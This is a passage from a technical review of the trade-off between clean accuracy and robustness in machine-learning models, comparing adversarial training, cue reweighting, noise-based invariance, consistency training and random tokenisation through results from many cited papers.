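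Unlabelled data can help too. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra inputs, and a second model trains on perturbed versions of both these and the original data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its worst-case accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary model trained with the same extra images scored 96.4% on clean inputs, still 4.6 points higher. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the amount of training data matters greatly, because it is hard to learn a robust classifier that works on new inputs.

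### Classes that are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An input that an adversary moves by less than r is then still closest to its own class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is right on every input, clean or changed.

They checked this condition on four image data sets, measuring the distance between two images by the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart. The usual adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.031, so a separation of 0.062 would be enough. They had to remove a few duplicated or very noisy images before two of the other sets met the condition. Tsipras and colleagues' data fail it because random noise makes the classes overlap.

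This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for these images, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 83.5% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network fit its training data, getting 99.8% of the clean images right, but did much worse on new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved several of the robust methods on both clean and attacked images.

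In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate on clean data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, nearly always of the same or a related design. The robust models' average clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 points lower, depending on the data set and the type of perturbation. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. These figures don't show whether the loss is unavoidable or comes from a failure of training. On the largest CIFAR-10 list, the robust model that came closest to the best ordinary classifier combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, which fits the film-review example.

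### Changes that can be undone

The result closest to the spacing problem is from Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They group inputs into sets whose members are versions of one another, such as slightly rotated copies of one picture. They assume that no input belongs to two sets and that the label has the same probabilities for every member of a set. Given these assumptions, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the worst-case loss also minimizes the clean loss.

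Ignoring the differences between versions of an input need not reduce clean accuracy. Let C be the set of versions that an input belongs to, and W the version that the model receives. We assume that W reveals nothing about the label Y beyond what C reveals, so I(Y;W|C), the information lost by ignoring W, is zero. Clean accuracy can even improve, as it did on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that naturally vary in angle.

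The theorem applies to transformations that form a group, which requires, among other things, that every change can be undone. The small pixel changes that Tsipras and colleagues study don't sort images into separate sets, because one image can lie within reach of two others that are not within reach of each other.

Changes to spacing vary in how well they meet these conditions:

| Change | Can a reader recover the original? | Is the right answer the same for all versions? |
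|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces between the words of a film review | Yes | Yes |
| Spaces between all characters, as in AntSpeak | Yes | Yes |
| Different capitals | Not always ("US" and "us") | Nearly always |
| Deleted spaces | Not always ("now here" and "nowhere") | Usually |
| Different indentation in Python | No | No |

AntSpeak removes only the distinction between capital and lowercase letters. Its spacing is reversible, because deleting every second character restores the original spaces. None of these theorems rules out a model reading AntSpeak almost as well as clean text, so models' large losses on it are failures of learning.

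Deleting spaces is different because it loses information and so can't belong to a group. "Now here" and "nowhere" both become "nowhere". The two can still share a set of texts with the same letters, but the right answer differs within that set because the spaces carry information that the letters lack. A model that had to treat both texts alike would get one wrong, even on clean text. Yang and colleagues' condition also fails, since the two are only one edit apart.

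A model can do well on text with deleted spaces without being invariant to spacing. It can use spaces when they are present and guess from context when they are missing. Some texts will remain ambiguous without their spaces, which limits accuracy on perturbed text but need not reduce accuracy on clean text.

The same reasoning applies to a boundary predictor, where Y is whether a chunk ends. H-Net could often find the end of a word when the space was removed, so the letters already carry much of the same information as the space. A predictor that saw plenty of text on both sides would probably lose little by ignoring spaces, but one that sees only a single byte ahead would lose more, because the space is often its clearest evidence.

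### The geometric blind spot

If a cue does carry extra information, ordinary training gives a model no reason to drop it. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, turns this into a lower limit on how sensitive a model must be. In his simplest setting, the target is

y = signal + ρn + noise,

where n is the nuisance, a random quantity with variance 1, and ρ is its strength. A predictor that ignores n misses a term with variance ρ², so its squared error is higher by ρ². The best predictor therefore has to respond to n. If the later part of the network can magnify a change by a factor of at most L, the internal representation must move by at least ρ/L when n changes by one unit.

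As ρ shrinks, the error added by ignoring the nuisance falls faster than the sensitivity removed. Ignoring it removes a sensitivity of 1 and adds 1 to the squared error when ρ = 1, but removes a sensitivity of 0.1 and adds only 0.01 when ρ = 0.1. Ignoring a weak cue therefore adds little error, at least when it is the only one ignored.

Rajput proves the limit only for linear models with normally distributed data and squared error. He extends it to other losses, but without exact constants. In an image experiment, he reports that the limits were 100 to 1,000 times too loose. The limits also don't apply when the nuisance adds no information beyond the signal (I(Y;W|C) = 0).

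He places SST-2, the film-review data that Singh used, roughly in that category. Penalizing changes in BERT's internal representation reduced the representation's average movement under synonym paraphrases from 4.38 to 1.01 and lowered accuracy by 0.69 points. That drop would be six sentences on the standard validation set of 872, so the penalty may not have really reduced accuracy. In an image experiment, clean accuracy was 70.4% with ordinary training, 80.3% with noisy copies added, and 80.5% with both the copies and the penalty, so the extra examples account for nearly all of the gain.

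### Too much invariance

A model can also be too stable. Take a task with two possible answers, and let A be clean accuracy and S the share of answers that stay the same under a perturbation. If the perturbation flips right and wrong answers equally often, perturbed accuracy is

AS + (1 − A)(1 − S).

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and points out that stability lowers perturbed accuracy when a model is right less than half the time. A model with A = 40% scores 50% if half its answers flip, but 40% if none do.

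That formula still assumes that the right answer never changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study edits that change the right answer but not the model's answer. One example is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel black or white. Small changes in grey level rarely affect it, so it is very robust. But this first step can make two images identical even when a person sees a 1 in one and a 4 in the other. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that researchers should track sensitivity, invariance and accuracy together.

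Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on a model with a mathematical guarantee. The model provably gives the correct label for 87% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, even if an adversary changes every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They altered 100 test images within that limit. For each one, a program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the pixel values towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. This happened for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones.

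On the 100 automatic alterations, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as guaranteed. Its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 manual alterations, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the limit of 0.4 allowed changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

A model without any defence did better on images whose label had changed. With pixel changes limited to 0.4, it agreed with people on 51% of these images, compared with 8% for a model designed to resist such changes. These percentages are rough because they come from a few dozen images. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against larger and larger changes, agreement with people fell steadily.

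Such a model can still do well on the normal test because some shortcuts are extremely robust. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel. Passing a robustness test therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the intended feature.

The same problem occurs in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Standard adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer under harmless edits. They found that it can also make the model more likely to keep its answer when a small edit changes the correct answer.

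The five HellaSwag perturbations can't detect this failure, because the test counts the original ending as correct even when an edit changes the meaning. A model that ignored spaces entirely would lose no accuracy on this test when the spacing changed. Detecting the failure would require pairs such as "The doctor is now here" and "The doctor is nowhere", with a different correct answer for each.

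## Which training methods reduce reliance on cues, and at what cost?

Training methods can reduce reliance on a cue by making the model ignore it altogether or by training the model on texts where the cue fails. Ignoring an informative cue can lower clean accuracy, because the model loses the information the cue carried. Most older methods for language models tried to make models ignore cues, often by reweighting training examples.

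### Giving more weight to the exceptions

In the film-review example, letter case agrees with sentiment in 95% of reviews. Reweighting makes the other 5% count for more. One version, which Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested along with two other methods, starts with a model that uses only the cue. If that model gives the right label of an example a probability p, training multiplies the example's loss by 1 − p. For the film reviews, p is 0.95 where the case is right and 0.05 where it is wrong, so the total weights are:

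```
case right:   95% of reviews × 0.05  =  0.0475
case wrong:    5% of reviews × 0.95  =  0.0475
```

In the weighted data, letter case matches the label exactly half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. The best rule now follows the content, which lowers clean accuracy by 15 points but raises accuracy after the coin tosses by 30. Also, because the weights are so uneven, 10,000 reviews give only about as much statistical information as 1,900 equally weighted ones.

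The second method, product of experts, adds the log-odds from the cue-only model to those of the main model during training, so the main model has to learn only what the cue doesn't explain. At test time, only the main model is used. In the film-review example, it would learn the content's log-odds of 1.39 and give the case no weight.

Both methods tend to lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych proposed the third method, confidence regularisation, in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), to avoid that loss. An ordinarily trained teacher gives each label j a probability P_j, and the student learns from softened versions of these probabilities:

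P_j^(1−β) / Σ_k P_k^(1−β),

where β is the probability that the cue-only model gives to the right label. With two labels and β = 0.8, a teacher's 95% becomes 64%. The student still learns from every example, but it gains less from being confident where the cue alone would have been enough. Utama and colleagues reported a gain of seven points on HANS, a test in which the words that two sentences share are misleading, with no loss on ordinary data.

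### Debiased models can switch to another cue

A better score on a test like HANS shows that a model relies less on one cue, but not what it relies on instead. To find out, Ravichander and colleagues built six data sets, each with a task to learn and two planted cues, and trained BERT to avoid only the first cue.

In one data set, the model decides whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The first cue is the verb, where "hate" is replaced with "like" for synonyms and "love" for antonyms. The second cue is an opening phrase added to each sentence, and the two phrases match only for synonyms.

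Without correction, BERT's answers followed the first cue 90% of the time and the second 75% of the time, where 50% means no influence. Reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation all reduced the first figure to 50% or below. But the second rose to 83% with confidence regularisation and to 100% with the other two methods. On sentences with neither cue, accuracy was 67.6% without correction and between 66.6% and 70.1% with it.

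Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the second cue in all six tasks, and confidence regularisation did so in three. Average accuracy on tests without cues fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.7% with reweighting, 73.2% with product of experts and 71.3% with confidence regularisation. In two of the tasks, BERT scored at chance on these tests even before the methods were applied. It had apparently learned only the cues in those tasks, so discouraging one cue was unlikely to lead it to the intended solution.

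*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that in images, too, methods that made a network rely less on one cue could make it rely more on another. Its main data set shows city and country cars, and the two cues are the background and a second object, which both usually match the type of car. The study also found that a wide range of image models respond to watermarks, a cue that the usual tests had missed.

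LaBonte and Muthukumar's account of training helps explain why a model may switch to another feature when a method removes a cue's contribution. The examples that the model had fit using the cue start to affect the weights again, and training may settle on the next easiest feature.

### Thousands of cues at once

Dealing with many cues at once might prevent such a switch. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried this with nearly every word that occurs at least 100 times in a data set. They searched for weights for the examples that would make each word equally common with every label.

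In SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, 2,368 training examples with the word "nobody" are labelled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. Giving the three labels equal weight among examples with "nobody" would put two-thirds of the weight on those 13. Each would then count about 364 times as much as one of the contradictions, and a model could memorise so few examples.

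The weights reduced the correlations between words and labels in three of the four data sets but did not remove them entirely. Serrano and colleagues then trained new models on the weighted data and checked whether the models were more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than with an unusual one. The difference in accuracy shrank somewhat, but the evidence for it remained strong, even in models that had not first been trained on other text.

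The same weights had strengthened the correlations between word pairs and labels, so a model could recover much of the original bias from the pairs. Serrano and colleagues conclude that balancing single words and longer phrases at the same time is probably not feasible, and that changing the data alone will not solve the problem.

Their test has two limitations. It measures how unlikely the difference is to arise by chance, so with a large test set, even a small difference can seem very unlikely to be chance. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or contain more labelling mistakes, so a model could do worse on them without relying on the word.

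Some later results for reweighting are better, at least for one known cue. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) includes Just Train Twice in its comparisons, which trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples that the first got wrong. On the waterbird pictures, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%.

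That training set included some waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. When Pal and colleagues removed these exceptions and trained on the raw pictures, worst-group accuracy was 18.8% with Just Train Twice and 23.9% with ordinary training. Without exceptions in the data, reweighting has no counterexamples to emphasise. These benchmarks also measure reliance on one known cue at a time, so they can't show whether the models switched to another. Singh's test of a regulariser on capital letters has the same limitation.

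### Adding noise to a cue

Pal and colleagues propose a method that needs no exceptions. They add random noise to the features they suspect are cues, and train the classifier to give the same output with and without the noise. When the noise is small, this is equivalent to penalising the gradient of the model's output with respect to those features.

The derivation is short for a model with a single output f. Let g be the gradient along the cue, which is how much f changes when the cue's value rises by one unit. Add noise ε with a mean of 0 and a variance of s². If the noise is small, f changes by about εg. The consistency term in the loss is the average squared change:

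E[(εg)²] = s²g².

The smaller the gradient, the smaller this term, and it is zero when the output doesn't depend on the cue at all.

The noise also affects the ordinary classification loss. Positive and negative noise cancel to a first approximation, which leaves half of s² times the loss's second derivative along the cue. For a linear model with logistic loss, this adds

½s²g²P(1 − P),

where P is the predicted probability of "positive". It is another penalty on the gradient, and it is strongest where the model is least certain. In a neural network, there is also a term that depends on how sharply the output curves. The theorem of Pal and colleagues covers models with many outputs and many noisy features.

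For the film reviews, a simple method is to add a penalty of λw² to the training loss, where w is the model's weight on letter case. Without the penalty, the weights approach 2.94 for case and 1.39 for content. At λ = 0.07, both are about 1.04. When case and content disagree, the model follows case below that value of λ and content above it. No setting gives intermediate behavior, so the penalty can't prevent the loss of clean accuracy that comes from ignoring the cue.

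Pal and colleagues also need a way to decide where to add the noise. They train an encoder together with the classifier to compress each image into a short list of numbers, which ideally vary independently. In each batch of training images, they measure how strongly each number correlates with the label and add noise to it in proportion. They assume that cues correlate with the label more strongly than the intended features do. This is true in the film reviews, where the correlation is 0.9 for the case and 0.6 for the content. If the content were the better predictor, it would get more noise than the case.

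### Is there a cost when no shortcut exists?

The results in *Shortcut Invariance* contradict the claim in its introduction that performance does not degrade when the data contain no shortcut. Its main test uses coloured handwritten digits, which the model must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Pal and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time.

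When colour carried no information, ordinary training reached 74.4% accuracy on the normal test and the noise method reached 68.8%. The noise method therefore lost almost a quarter of ordinary training's margin over chance, which was 50%. Pal and colleagues acknowledge a modest loss of accuracy, which they say is expected from any method that enforces invariance.

Pal and colleagues' choice of where to add noise may explain this. If colour is uninformative, the features most correlated with the label describe shape, so the noise is added to features the model needs. They expect the damage to be mild because the noise is then spread over several features.

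The noise method did much better when there was a shortcut. When colour matched the label in 90% of training images, ordinary training scored 83.2% on the normal test and 27.3% on a test that reversed the link between colour and label. The noise method scored 72.1% and 71.5%. If real use resembles a mixture of the two tests, the noise method is more accurate when more than about 20% of the images come from the reversed test.

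Adding equally strong noise to every feature did not help, so the noise has to target particular features. The encoder also had to separate colour from shape. When it didn't, accuracy on the reversed test fell to about 10%.

The method reduced clean accuracy less on photographs. With features from a pretrained network, average accuracy on a set of celebrity portraits fell from 95.6% to 92.9%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%. Average accuracy on the waterbird photographs fell from 97.3% to 93.1%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 87.3%.

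All of these experiments use images. A developer who wants a text model to ignore spacing already knows the cue, so they can change the spaces directly instead of using correlations to find it.

### Asking for the same answer twice

Consistency training does this with perturbed inputs. In its basic form, the loss for a text x and an altered version x′ is

ordinary loss + λ × D(f(x), f(x′)),

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are. A model that gives the same output for every text makes D zero, so only the ordinary loss keeps it accurate.

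Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, tested this on a small model that sorts spoken-style commands into eight types, such as email or weather requests. The model is meant for caching, where a program stores the plan for one command and reuses it for others with the same meaning. Consistency matters because two phrasings can share a plan only if the model assigns them the same type.

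Basu trained a model with 22 million parameters on eight examples per type. He made three variants of each example by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalised the model when its prediction for a variant differed from its prediction for the original. Accuracy fell from 91.56% to 90.92%, consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0%, and training took more than three times as long.

Basu describes these changes as within noise. Over five runs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one point, so the result is compatible with a small gain or a small loss. Basu's explanation is that the model's normal training already pulls examples of the same type together, which leaves little for the penalty to add. Deleting a word can also change what a command means, so the model may have learned the wrong thing from some of the variants.

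On a second data set, with 20 types, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8% and accuracy stayed near 21.6%. That result is hard to interpret because elsewhere in the paper the same kind of model scores 55.3% on this data set with the same number of examples per type. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a consistency loss will improve consistency, but a test of one small classifier is weak evidence about large language models.

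### Using the original model as the target

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) uses a form of consistency training that a model can't satisfy by giving the same output for every prompt. A frozen copy of the original model receives the prompt with its normal tokens. The model being trained receives the same text split into different tokens and learns to match the frozen copy's output.

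One version of their loss compares the probabilities for the next token at each position of an answer that the reference wrote:

D = Σ_j KL(P_ref(next token | normal prompt) ‖ P_student(next token | retokenised prompt)),

where both models have also read the answer up to position j. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the reference gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is

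0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23.

For each prompt, the program draws eight random tokenisations and trains on the two with the largest loss. It also trains on the normal tokenisation to keep the student's ordinary behaviour close to the reference's.

In theory, invariance to the prompt's tokenisation should not make predictions worse. Let C be the text of the prompt, W its tokenisation and Y the continuation. A program chooses W at random without using Y, so W adds no information about Y once C is known, and I(Y;W|C) = 0. Wolf and colleagues prove that retokenising only the prompt during training leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged.

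In practice, training with the loss above still reduced accuracy. OLMo 2 7B lost 3.9 points on MMLU, 3.3 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 4.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, each lost more than 20 points on IFEval.

For OLMo, a control experiment suggests that the retokenised prompts were not the main cause of the drop in benchmark scores. Wolf and colleagues also used a simpler loss, in which the student learns to predict the reference's answer. With normal prompts only, this lowered the average score on the three benchmarks by 4.3 points. With retokenised prompts, the drop was 4.3 points when training used the two worst tokenisations and 2.7 when it used all eight.

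The source of the answers mattered much more. When the model learned from ready-made answers to the ordinary instructions instead of the reference model's own answers, it lost an average of 12.4 points. Most of these variants had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But much of the loss that appears to come from invariance may instead come from further training on a narrow set of prompts.

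The number of different prompts also mattered. With the loss above, Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell by 7.5 points after training on the full set of prompts, but by 33.8 points after training on a quarter of the prompts with four times as many tokenisations of each, so the extra tokenisations did not make up for having fewer prompts. A variant that matches the models' internal activations along the answer was less sensitive to the number of prompts, losing at most 8.1 points across all the prompt sets.

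### Does the invariance carry over?

Wolf and colleagues trained a model on instructions, then measured how much changing the tokens disturbed its predictions on new instructions and other kinds of text. Training with the KL loss removed 73% of the original model's sensitivity to these changes on new instructions, and 34–41% on encyclopedia prose, code and school arithmetic. About half of this reduction therefore carried over to the other kinds of text.

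Part of the 73% also came from simply training on instructions, since ordinary fine-tuning with normal tokens removed 49% of the sensitivity on instructions. It removed none on code, so the effect on code is better evidence that the consistency loss taught the model something general about tokenisation.

Character edits are a harder test because they change the text itself. The training made the models' safety behaviour more stable under both retokenisation and misspelling. But when Wolf and colleagues replaced eight characters at random in harmless prompts, word overlap in the answers, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.20 to 0.25 whether or not the model had received consistency training. Word overlap is a crude measure, since two good answers can use different words, but it provides no evidence that the invariance extended to ordinary answers.

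### Random tokenisation

A simpler method divides the training text into tokens at random and trains the model in the usual way, without comparing outputs. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from StochasTok, which picks a token and replaces it with two shorter ones that spell the same text. "Washed" might become "wash" and "ed", and a second step might divide "wash" into "w" and "ash". The setting α controls the number of splits, and α = 0.5 means one split for every two original tokens.

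Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on questions about letters, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 94.0% with normal tokenization and 64.2% with random tokenization. After StochasTok with α = 0.5, it scored 94.8% and 94.3%. With 500 test questions, the 30-point gain on random tokenization is too large to be chance, though the 0.8-point gain on normal tokenization could be.

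StochasTok can't produce every possible division of a word, because every intermediate piece must also be a token in the vocabulary. "Revolution" can't become "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Steger and colleagues therefore also tried a method that chooses uniformly among all divisions with a given number of splits. When they searched for the most damaging tokenisation of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1% for ordinary fine-tuning but only to 69.6% for training with the uniform method.

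These results come from a narrow task in which seeing smaller pieces of words may itself be useful. Steger and colleagues also tested random tokenisation in pre-training, where the model has to predict the randomly divided tokens as well as read them. This clearly worsened its predictions on normal text. A model with 50 million parameters had a perplexity of 29.8 on normal text after ordinary pre-training and 53.1 after random tokenisation. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprisal per token, so random tokenisation added about 0.83 bits per token.

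Wolf and colleagues explain that if the tokens to be predicted are random, the model has to spread its probability over different ways of dividing the same text. This raises the lowest achievable loss by the entropy of the random choice. If a word has four equally likely divisions, for example, the minimum loss rises by 2 bits, however well the model predicts the word itself. Randomising only the input avoids this increase.

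On BLiMP, which tests whether a model chooses the grammatical sentence from a pair, random pre-training lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 83.0% with normal tokens but raised it from 69.0% to 80.4% with random tokens.

It did not make the small model more robust overall to changes in the text. On the TokSuite questions, which include misspelled and oddly spaced text, accuracy with normal tokens fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose for some kinds of change, such as keyboard errors (from 29.3% to 41.5%), and fell for others, such as contractions (from 58.5% to 41.5%). Each kind has only a few dozen questions, so the differences for individual kinds are uncertain.

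### Ignoring a cue or coping without it

The table compares accuracy in percent before and after each method. The last column uses the robustness test each paper reports, so its figures are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when the cue fails or the input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, in Pal and colleagues | Waterbirds | 97.3 → 93.3 | 72.6 → 86.7 (worst group) |
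| Reweighting against one cue, in Ravichander and colleagues | Average of six tasks | Not given | 74.2 → 73.7 (no cues) |
| Targeted noise, in Pal and colleagues | Digits with a colour cue | 83.2 → 72.1 | 27.3 → 71.5 (cue reversed) |
| Targeted noise, in Pal and colleagues | Digits without a colour cue | 74.4 → 68.8 | 73.8 → 69.9 |
| Consistency penalty, in Basu | Commands, eight types | 91.6 → 90.9 | Not given |
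| Consistency with a reference, in Wolf and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, average of three benchmarks | 70.1 → 66.1 | Not given |
| Random tokens in fine-tuning, in Steger and colleagues | Questions about letters | 94.0 → 94.8 | 64.2 → 94.3 (random tokens) |
| Random tokens in pre-training, in Steger and colleagues | BLiMP | 84.8 → 83.0 | 69.0 → 80.4 (random tokens) |

Reweighting and targeted noise reduce a cue's influence on every input, including those where the cue points to the correct answer. The whitespace penalty does the same, since it discourages boundaries at spaces even in normally spaced text. If the cue was informative, clean accuracy has to fall unless the model gets better at using the content.

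Random tokenisation of the input, by contrast, adds new versions of the training texts without changing the right answers, so the best response to a normal text stays the same. The model can keep using familiar tokens where they appear and learn another way to process text where they don't. Fine-tuning the byte-level student on perturbed HellaSwag questions had the same advantage, and it too raised perturbed accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

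Consistency training can improve a model's answers to altered text or worsen its answers to clean text, depending on the training target. If the loss only compares two outputs of the same model, either change can reduce it. With a frozen reference as the target, only improving the answer to the altered text reduces the loss, because a change in the clean answer moves the model away from the target.

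This works only if the altered text still contains the information the model needs. Splitting the same text into different tokens always preserves that information, but deleting spaces sometimes doesn't. For example, "now here" and "nowhere" become identical, so training would require two different answers to the same input.

The model must also be able to detect when the cue has failed. It usually can with oddly spaced text, but not with reviews whose letter case was chosen by coin toss. If such reviews make up more than a third of the training data, training on them makes the model ignore letter case everywhere, as a penalty would.

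For a boundary predictor, this approach would mean keeping normally spaced training text, with boundaries at the spaces, and adding text with missing or extra spaces, with boundaries still at the ends of words. The predictor could then use spaces when they are present and rely on the letters otherwise. Trim Data covered only text with every space missing. The main network would also need to train on the new examples, because even a good predictor will sometimes divide damaged text into chunks the network has never seen.
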